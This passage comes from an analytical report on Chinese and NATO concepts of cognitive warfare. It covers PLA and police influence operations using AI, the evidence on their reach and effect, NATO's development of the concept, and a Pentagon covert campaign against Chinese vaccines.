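These requests are a small part of the 9,000, which also cover areas such as autonomous vehicles and smart manufacturing. Probasco and colleagues did not count how many concerned cognition, because many requests were vague or fitted several categories. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. A request is also not evidence that a supplier delivered a working system or that a unit used it. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so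 outsiders cannot easily check the details.

In February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga saw no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. The CSET study shows that the PLA was seeking tools for this purpose around that time. There is still no evidence that a PLA unit has used them on a foreign public.

It has also become harder to say which unit that would be. Base 311 belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in April 2024, leaving separate forces for aerospace, cyberspace and information support. Base 311 most likely moved to the Cyberspace Force, which inherited the old force's network warfare role, but this is an inference and China has not announced it.

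### Who runs the known operations

Few public accusations name the PLA. In 2016 Taiwan in effect accused the PLA Air Force of disinformation over a photograph that seemed to show a Chinese bomber within sight of Taiwan's Jade Mountain. In 2018 it blamed the Strategic Support Force for interfering in its local elections through social media, but gave no specific public evidence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga assumes that the PLA is relatively good at covert influence, partly because outsiders rarely trace operations to it. But outsiders would also trace few operations to the PLA if it conducted very few.

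Chinese police ran the best-documented recent operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help in October 2025 with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports by the user described "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The user also claimed the teams had experimented with Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which they could run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm every claim, but found matching hashtags and images online.

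Private companies run some influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts. One probably belonged to a technology company working for provincial governments in China. Its staff posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. The other group used the vocabulary of China's public security system and wrote some of its material in traditional Chinese for readers in Taiwan. OpenAI could not identify the institution behind this group.

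In other cases investigators can trace an operation to China but no further. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, removed in late 2025, that posed as Taiwanese volunteers and criticised the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). Its pages, with names such as Taiwan Gossip Net, invited people to submit anonymous complaints about public affairs. The network had its own Android app and spent about $15,000 on advertising.

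A Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces low-quality articles, accidentally left part of an AI prompt in a published post. The prompt asked for an article of up to 500 words in traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience. The operator removed the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the editing history (Jao, 2026, *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*). The prompt is good evidence of AI use and of the intended audience, but it does not show who ordered the article.

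Taiwan's National Security Bureau attributes a much larger volume of material to China but does not break it down by Chinese organisation. The bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48 per cent from 1.69 million in the same period of 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*). The bureau said China was using AI to make videos and study candidates and polls. Part of the increase could come from better detection, and "disputed" information need not be false.

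Taiwan's police gave a much smaller figure before the local elections of 28 November 2026. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that by 16 November the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and passed 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, to the judicial authorities. A senior police official said the perpetrators hid their locations, which made it hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China. Some of it may have been ordinary domestic politics.

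Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwan's elections or spreading disinformation. Its Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond when Lee asked about the bureau's latest figures.

### Whether it works

An operation can produce many posts that hardly anyone sees. People who see them may not change their minds, and those who do may not act differently. The public evidence is good on how much operations post, patchy on how many people they reach, and very thin on whether they change opinions or decisions.

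| Operation | Likely operator | Output | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook network aimed at Taiwan, removed in late 2025 | Unidentified, in China | 154 accounts and 23 Pages | About 93,000 followers | Meta |
| Campaign against Takaichi, from October 2025 | Police | Memes, videos and hashtags; platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days | At most 4 views per YouTube video and 108 per image on the art site Pixiv | OpenAI |
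| Posts by one "cyber special operations" unit | Police | More than 50,000 posts on Western platforms | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments | OpenAI |
| Data centre campaign, reported June 2026 | Private contractor | Comments and images on X | Little or no visible engagement | OpenAI |

Fewer than 1 post in 300 drew a substantial response, by the police unit's own count. The Taiwan network did better, although some of its followers may be fake accounts or may never read the posts. Harassing individuals may also have been more effective than mass persuasion. The police reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, and OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly.

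Propagandists who use AI still have to find an audience. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single batch generated with ChatGPT by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The size of the existing audience therefore probably mattered far more than the use of AI. This may be why Beijing still relies on real people. A Reuters investigation with the Taiwanese research group IORG found that Chinese state media were increasingly amplifying Taiwanese critics of the DPP.

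AI has also failed to make fake networks invisible, as some PLA authors hoped it would. Meta found generative AI in every influence network described in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), but still caught them through their behaviour and technical traces. The report lists no network from China. However, Meta can count only the networks it catches, and OpenAI cannot see what operators do with models on their own computers. The public record therefore probably overrepresents careless operators, which makes Chinese influence work look less effective than it is.

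Experiments give a better idea of what AI can do once it has someone's attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. The most persuasive setup shifted participants' agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, a large effect for one conversation. Tailoring the arguments to personal information added less than one point on average, which casts doubt on PLA writers' high expectations for "precision" attacks. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate.

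These results are consistent with the low engagement in the table, because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a covert operator must first get strangers to pay attention. Even a model that is persuasive in a long conversation can have little effect through a video with only four views.

Taiwan's 2026 local elections did not go as Beijing would have wished. *What to Know About Taiwan's 2026 Local Election Outcomes* (Ronkin, 2026) reports that the opposition Kuomintang, which is friendlier to Beijing, lost three of the 14 top city and county posts it had won in 2022, while the DPP won ten. *Taiwan's Local Election is Bad News for Beijing*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the results as a challenge to Beijing's effort to stop Taiwan drifting towards permanent separation. The results are evidence against a very powerful effect on voters,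 but not against a small one, because the Kuomintang might have lost more without the interference.

War would differ from all of this in ways that could help or hurt the attacker. A forged order to retreat needs to fool only a few officers for an hour, and an attacker could save its best accounts and fakes for that moment. People cut off from reliable news might also believe things they would normally check. But they would know who was attacking them and have strong reasons to distrust anything urging surrender. Neither a count of shares nor an experiment on British political opinions can show which effect would be stronger.

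Some researchers reply that persuasion is the wrong test because China mainly wants to spread distrust. Experts told Chew that disinformation may be meant to create doubt rather than to help a particular candidate. Jao adds that when fakes become common, people may stop believing anything, and politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Jao also cites research by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues suggesting that China aims to distract the public and change the subject. That research examined posts written for readers inside China, so it is weaker evidence about operations against Taiwan.

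The reply is plausible, but a post still has to reach people to spread distrust. Official warnings could also spread distrust by convincing people that fakes are everywhere, even if few have seen one. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare trust over time among people who had and had not seen such material. Without that comparison, almost any result could count as success, because Taiwan's parties give voters many reasons to distrust one another regardless of what China does.

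Distrust would also have advantages and disadvantages for the PLA in a war. It could lead people in Taiwan to ignore their government's instructions or doubt a real video of their president. But the plan for incapacitating Taipei also depends on residents believing Beijing's promises, and people who have learned to doubt everything they see online would have no reason to believe those either.

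## NATO's concept of cognitive warfare compared with the Chinese one

Western militaries have a similar concept, which they call cognitive warfare. NATO's version is the most developed, and it raises many of the same problems as the Chinese one, including how broadly to define the term.

### How NATO's concept developed

Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command that prepares the alliance for future wars, began studying cognitive warfare in 2020 through its Innovation Hub. In the Hub's first study, du Cluzel (2021) argued that every war is ultimately a clash of human wills and urged NATO to recognise a sixth "human domain" beside air, land, sea, space and cyber. Du Cluzel also thought NATO would need the means to harm its opponents' cognitive abilities. ACT sponsored the study but attached a disclaimer that nobody could quote it as an official statement.

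The Hub and ENSC, a French engineering school, organised the first NATO scientific meeting on cognitive warfare on 21 June 2021. The proceedings were published as *Cognitive Warfare* (Claverie, Prébot and colleagues, 2022). Also in 2021, NATO's Warfighting Capstone Concept, a long-term plan for its forces, made "cognitive superiority" one of five priorities. NATO's working definition of cognitive superiority, quoted in *A Primer On The Functional Trinity Of The Information Environment*, is to understand more and decide better than one's adversaries. This is a more modest goal than the PLA's mind superiority, because an army could achieve it through good intelligence and training, without influencing anyone else's thinking.

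NATO's Allied Command Transformation was still drafting a full concept in July 2024, with contributions from more than 20 member countries, according to *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024). The concept had been "recently approved" by September 2026, according to *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal.

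ACT's earlier exploratory concept, quoted in the newsletter 360isr, defined cognitive warfare as "activities" that affect attitudes and behaviour. The current definition is "the fight for cognitive superiority", in which opposing sides use deliberate, coordinated military and non-military activities, in peace and war, to "gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage". Supporters of the new wording want to separate the contest from its tools, so that propaganda is a tool of cognitive warfare as a torpedo is a tool of submarine warfare. But the definition doesn't make clear which activities belong to the contest, since almost anything a government does can affect what someone understands.

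### The Chief Scientist's report

The office of NATO's chief scientist, Steen Søndergaard, released the fullest public account of NATO's research, *Cognitive Warfare*, in December 2025. The report covers 20 research projects involving more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. It advises NATO's leaders but, according to its disclaimer, does not represent the official position of NATO or any government.

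NATO defines psychological operations as planned communication with approved audiences. Information operations coordinate military activities that affect the will, understanding and capability of approved parties. The researchers list five ways in which cognitive warfare differs from these:

- It uses any means to change behaviour through cognition, and the attacker need not know what the change will be.
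- It need not have a specific audience or objective.
- It is not solely a military problem or tied to a particular mission.
- It often aims to create chaos below the threshold of armed conflict.
- It combines many actions to create a "cognitive battlespace" in which to manipulate adversaries.

The list describes what NATO accuses its adversaries of doing better than it describes anything a NATO staff could plan. It also fits poorly with the current definition, which requires deliberate and coordinated activity. It is almost impossible to show that an attack has failed if it had no particular audience, objective or expected result.

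The researchers propose that NATO respond by degrading its adversaries' ability to influence people, improving the cognition of its own personnel and machines, and building resilience so that both can withstand attacks and recover.

### Five points of comparison

| Question | PLA writing | NATO writing |
|---|---|---|
| Is cognition a separate domain? | Usually yes, though official texts give it little space | No, it cuts across the five recognised domains |
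| Who may be targeted? | Leaders, soldiers and the public | The same groups, discussed mainly as victims |
| Does it happen in peacetime? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it offensive or defensive? | Both, often presented as defence | Mainly defensive research, with growing calls for offence |
| What is AI's role? | A way to predict and influence decisions | A threat, a tool and a possible target |

NATO has not adopted du Cluzel's sixth domain. This matters because PLA theorists, after calling the mind a domain, looked for a way to control it. In the sceptical study *Cognitive warfare*, Žilinčík (2026), a Czech-based scholar of strategy, objects that nobody can operate inside a mind as a ship operates at sea. An attacker can only create something for people to see or hear and hope that it affects them as intended. NATO has not avoided this confusion either, since its texts still sometimes refer to a "cognitive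 domain" and its Allied Command Transformation calls the brain "both the target and the weapon".

NATO and the PLA differ less over targets than it may seem. In *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), another Small Wars Journal article, the former American defence official Frank Hoffman contrasts Western analysts, who concentrate on social media and civilians, with PLA authors, who also want to confuse commanders in battle. This contrast applies less to NATO's scientists, who pay close attention to how an attack could disrupt a commander's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They say much less about whom NATO itself might target.

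Both sides describe a contest that never stops. Du Cluzel thought it potentially endless, because nobody can surrender or sign a peace treaty in this kind of conflict. But NATO, whose members must agree, finds it harder to act on this belief in peacetime than the Chinese military, which answers to one party. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* proposes standing rules that would let NATO act below the threshold of war without seeking new agreement each time.

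In the Chief Scientist's report, the researchers describe their studies as "purely defensive", but in the foreword Søndergaard calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare" and mentions the need to "predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour". Both statements can be true, because the first describes the studies and the second is about what NATO may do later. However, research on how people are deceived is also useful for deceiving them, and only six of the 20 projects are open to the public, so outsiders cannot check how defensive the rest are.

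Some people close to NATO's work on cognitive warfare want the alliance to do more than defend itself. Krewson (2025), the concept's architect, argues in a personal capacity in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* that NATO should also contest the cognitive space. Giordano (2026), who worked on NATO's early studies, describes using AI and neurotechnology to disrupt an adversary's understanding of events in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* recommends a continuous "narrative offense" that would send true, openly attributed information into rival countries and reserve deception for military opponents. These are individual proposals and don't show that NATO conducts such operations.

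NATO's researchers include "artificial cognition" among the possible targets of cognitive warfare, and Krewson likewise writes of attacks on "human and machine cognition". PLA authors disagree about whether a machine has cognition to attack. NATO has not fully settled the question either, because its researchers also define the goal of cognitive warfare as changing *human* decisions. If an attacker corrupted a drone's target-recognition software, the attack would fit Krewson's definition, but it would serve the researchers' stated goal only if it affected a person's decision.

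NATO's case also depends less on a particular forecast about AI. Du Cluzel shares the PLA enthusiasts' first premise, that victory means imposing one's will on people. The Chief Scientist's report does not include their second premise, that human decisions will matter more as machines take over the fighting. It presents AI mainly as a way to make existing forms of manipulation faster and more effective.

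### How each side uses the other

PLA writers took the cognitive domain from American doctrine, yet some Western writers treat the subject as a Chinese invention. Hoffman writes that the PLA introduced cognitive warfare more than a decade ago. In *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, Elisabeth Dick, a researcher at the Netherlands Defence Academy, traces the term to a 1996 American paper. Bazalgette and Janin's *Cognitive warfare* (2025) credits Vincent Stewart, an American general, with first using it in 2017. Dick's example shows that the term is older, although Stewart may have helped to popularise it.

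Each side also misreads the other. Chinese writers have shown an outdated enthusiasm for "neocortical warfare", and Zeng Huafeng made an unsupported claim about American brain-control weapons in Iraq. ACT describes China's idea of cognitive warfare as public opinion, psychological and legal influence. Those are the three warfares, an older framework that lacks much of what PLA writers have since added about AI and the brain.

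Western writers can misread NATO as well as China. Dick dates the formal adoption of cognitive warfare in NATO doctrine to 2020, but Allied Command Transformation was still developing its concept in 2024. Writers make much the same mistake when they treat a *PLA Daily* essay as Chinese doctrine.

These errors matter because each side uses the other's work to justify its own. Krewson cites GoLaxy, a Chinese company tied to state security agencies, whose leaked documents the *New York Times* reported on. GoLaxy claims to hold profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures, and its system recommended messages to weaken the Democratic Progressive Party in Taiwan's 2024 elections. This is good evidence that a Chinese company was building tools for targeted propaganda, but weaker evidence about the PLA, and GoLaxy may have exaggerated what its product can do.

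Žilinčík rejects the argument that a country should adopt a concept because its adversaries use it. Their use does not show that the concept works, and Russia's broad view of war did not prevent its poor performance in Ukraine in 2022. That is a sound warning against copying, but a country can still have good reason to study an ineffective concept if its opponents intend to act on it.

### The American campaign against Chinese vaccines

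China's foreign ministry has long said that the US government manipulates social media and spreads misinformation. The US government has done so in at least one well-documented case. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes a covert campaign that the US military ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021.

Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, many posing as Filipinos, that disparaged Chinese masks, Chinese test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. The US military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it tried to persuade Muslims that Chinese vaccines were forbidden because they contained pork gelatin. The Pentagon ran the campaign through its psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, over the objections of at least six senior State Department officials. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged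 the secret propaganda but gave no details.

This campaign would count as a cognitive domain operation under Liu Shuguang's definition, because a military used selected and misleading information in peacetime, under false identities, to change what foreign civilians believed. It was also a response to Chinese propaganda, including baseless suggestions that the coronavirus came from an American army laboratory. A 2019 order had already made such campaigns easier by giving competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat.

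As with many Chinese operations, the effect is unclear. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. Only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated by June 2021, but supplies were limited and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over one for dengue fever. The accounts were also poorly disguised, and Facebook told the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that its staff had easily identified them.

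The case supports Beijing's general complaint about American manipulation, and another supports its more specific fear of attempts to undermine the Party. In that second case, also reported by Reuters, President Trump authorised the Central Intelligence Agency in 2019 to use false identities on Chinese social media to turn public opinion against the government. Neither case supports Zeng's claims about brain weapons. The cases also don't show that the PLA was only copying or responding to these campaigns, since PLA writers were already discussing influence operations against foreign populations in 2016.

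Both were American operations, not NATO ones, and Reuters describes no use of AI in the vaccine campaign. That campaign still shows why a promise to use only open and truthful messages needs enforceable rules. The White House banned it in spring 2021, after it had run for about a year.

### Whether the term names anything new

Critics say cognitive warfare is either a new name for propaganda or so broad that it could mean anything. Dick divides the field into two camps. *Minimalists* treat it as a branch of information warfare or psychological operations that is always intentional and usually conducted by states. *Maximalists* include any means, even physical attacks, and any actor, from a government to an insurgent group, and do not require intent. Dick prefers the broader approach because it will still apply when attackers adopt new methods.

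A definition of cognitive warfare that leaves out intent is too broad, because every bombing frightens people and every government announcement affects what someone thinks. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* gives a better test, which is whether the attacker intended the effect on people's minds. Bombing a bridge to cut a supply route is not part of cognitive warfare, even if civilians lose faith in their government as a result, but bombing it in order to destroy that faith is. This test keeps the maximalists' wide range of methods and the minimalists' requirement of intent. It is hard to apply, though, because outsiders often cannot tell why an attacker chose a target.

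Hoffman reports that du Cluzel also distinguishes psychological warfare, which is meant to change what people think, from cognitive warfare, which is meant to change how they reason. Russia's response to the 2018 poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain comes close to an example of cognitive warfare. Moscow offered dozens of incompatible explanations, apparently to convince people that the truth was unknowable. But a campaign that tells voters a candidate is corrupt changes what they think, and most Chinese operations that investigators have documented are of this kind. Hoffman doubts that the distinction is valid or useful.

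Žilinčík would drop the term "cognitive warfare". He argues that war requires violence by both sides, so an online campaign to divide a society is better described as attempted subversion, and that analysts should identify the emotion it exploits, such as fear or anger. Other scholars had made similar proposals earlier. Hoffman objected in 2025 that subversion does not describe attacks on commanders during a war. His objection is fair, but armies already call many such attacks military deception.

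Defenders of the term accept that manipulation is old but argue that its scale, speed and personalisation are new. Krewson imagines an attacker using smartwatch data to send messages when someone is tired or upset. The claims about scale and speed are well founded, since software can produce and distribute messages far faster than human propagandists. The claim about personalisation has less support, since it added very little in the British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, and better tools do not by themselves create a new kind of war.

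A clearer definition would help governments decide what to count. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to propose one, according to Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) in *Cognitive Warfare*. They suggest measuring whether an attack makes its targets decide more slowly or make more mistakes, instead of counting how many people see a message. This would exclude much ineffective propaganda, but so far they have illustrated the approach only with an invented case.

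A vague definition also carries a political risk. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* warns that adversaries are most effective when they exploit real grievances with true information. If so, a foreign attack is hard to distinguish from legitimate criticism. The Chinese Communist Party already treats many unwelcome ideas as foreign infiltration, and a democratic government with a broad enough definition of cognitive warfare could begin to do the same. As a safeguard, the article proposes leaving the defence of public debate at home to civilian institutions, with the armed forces only in support.
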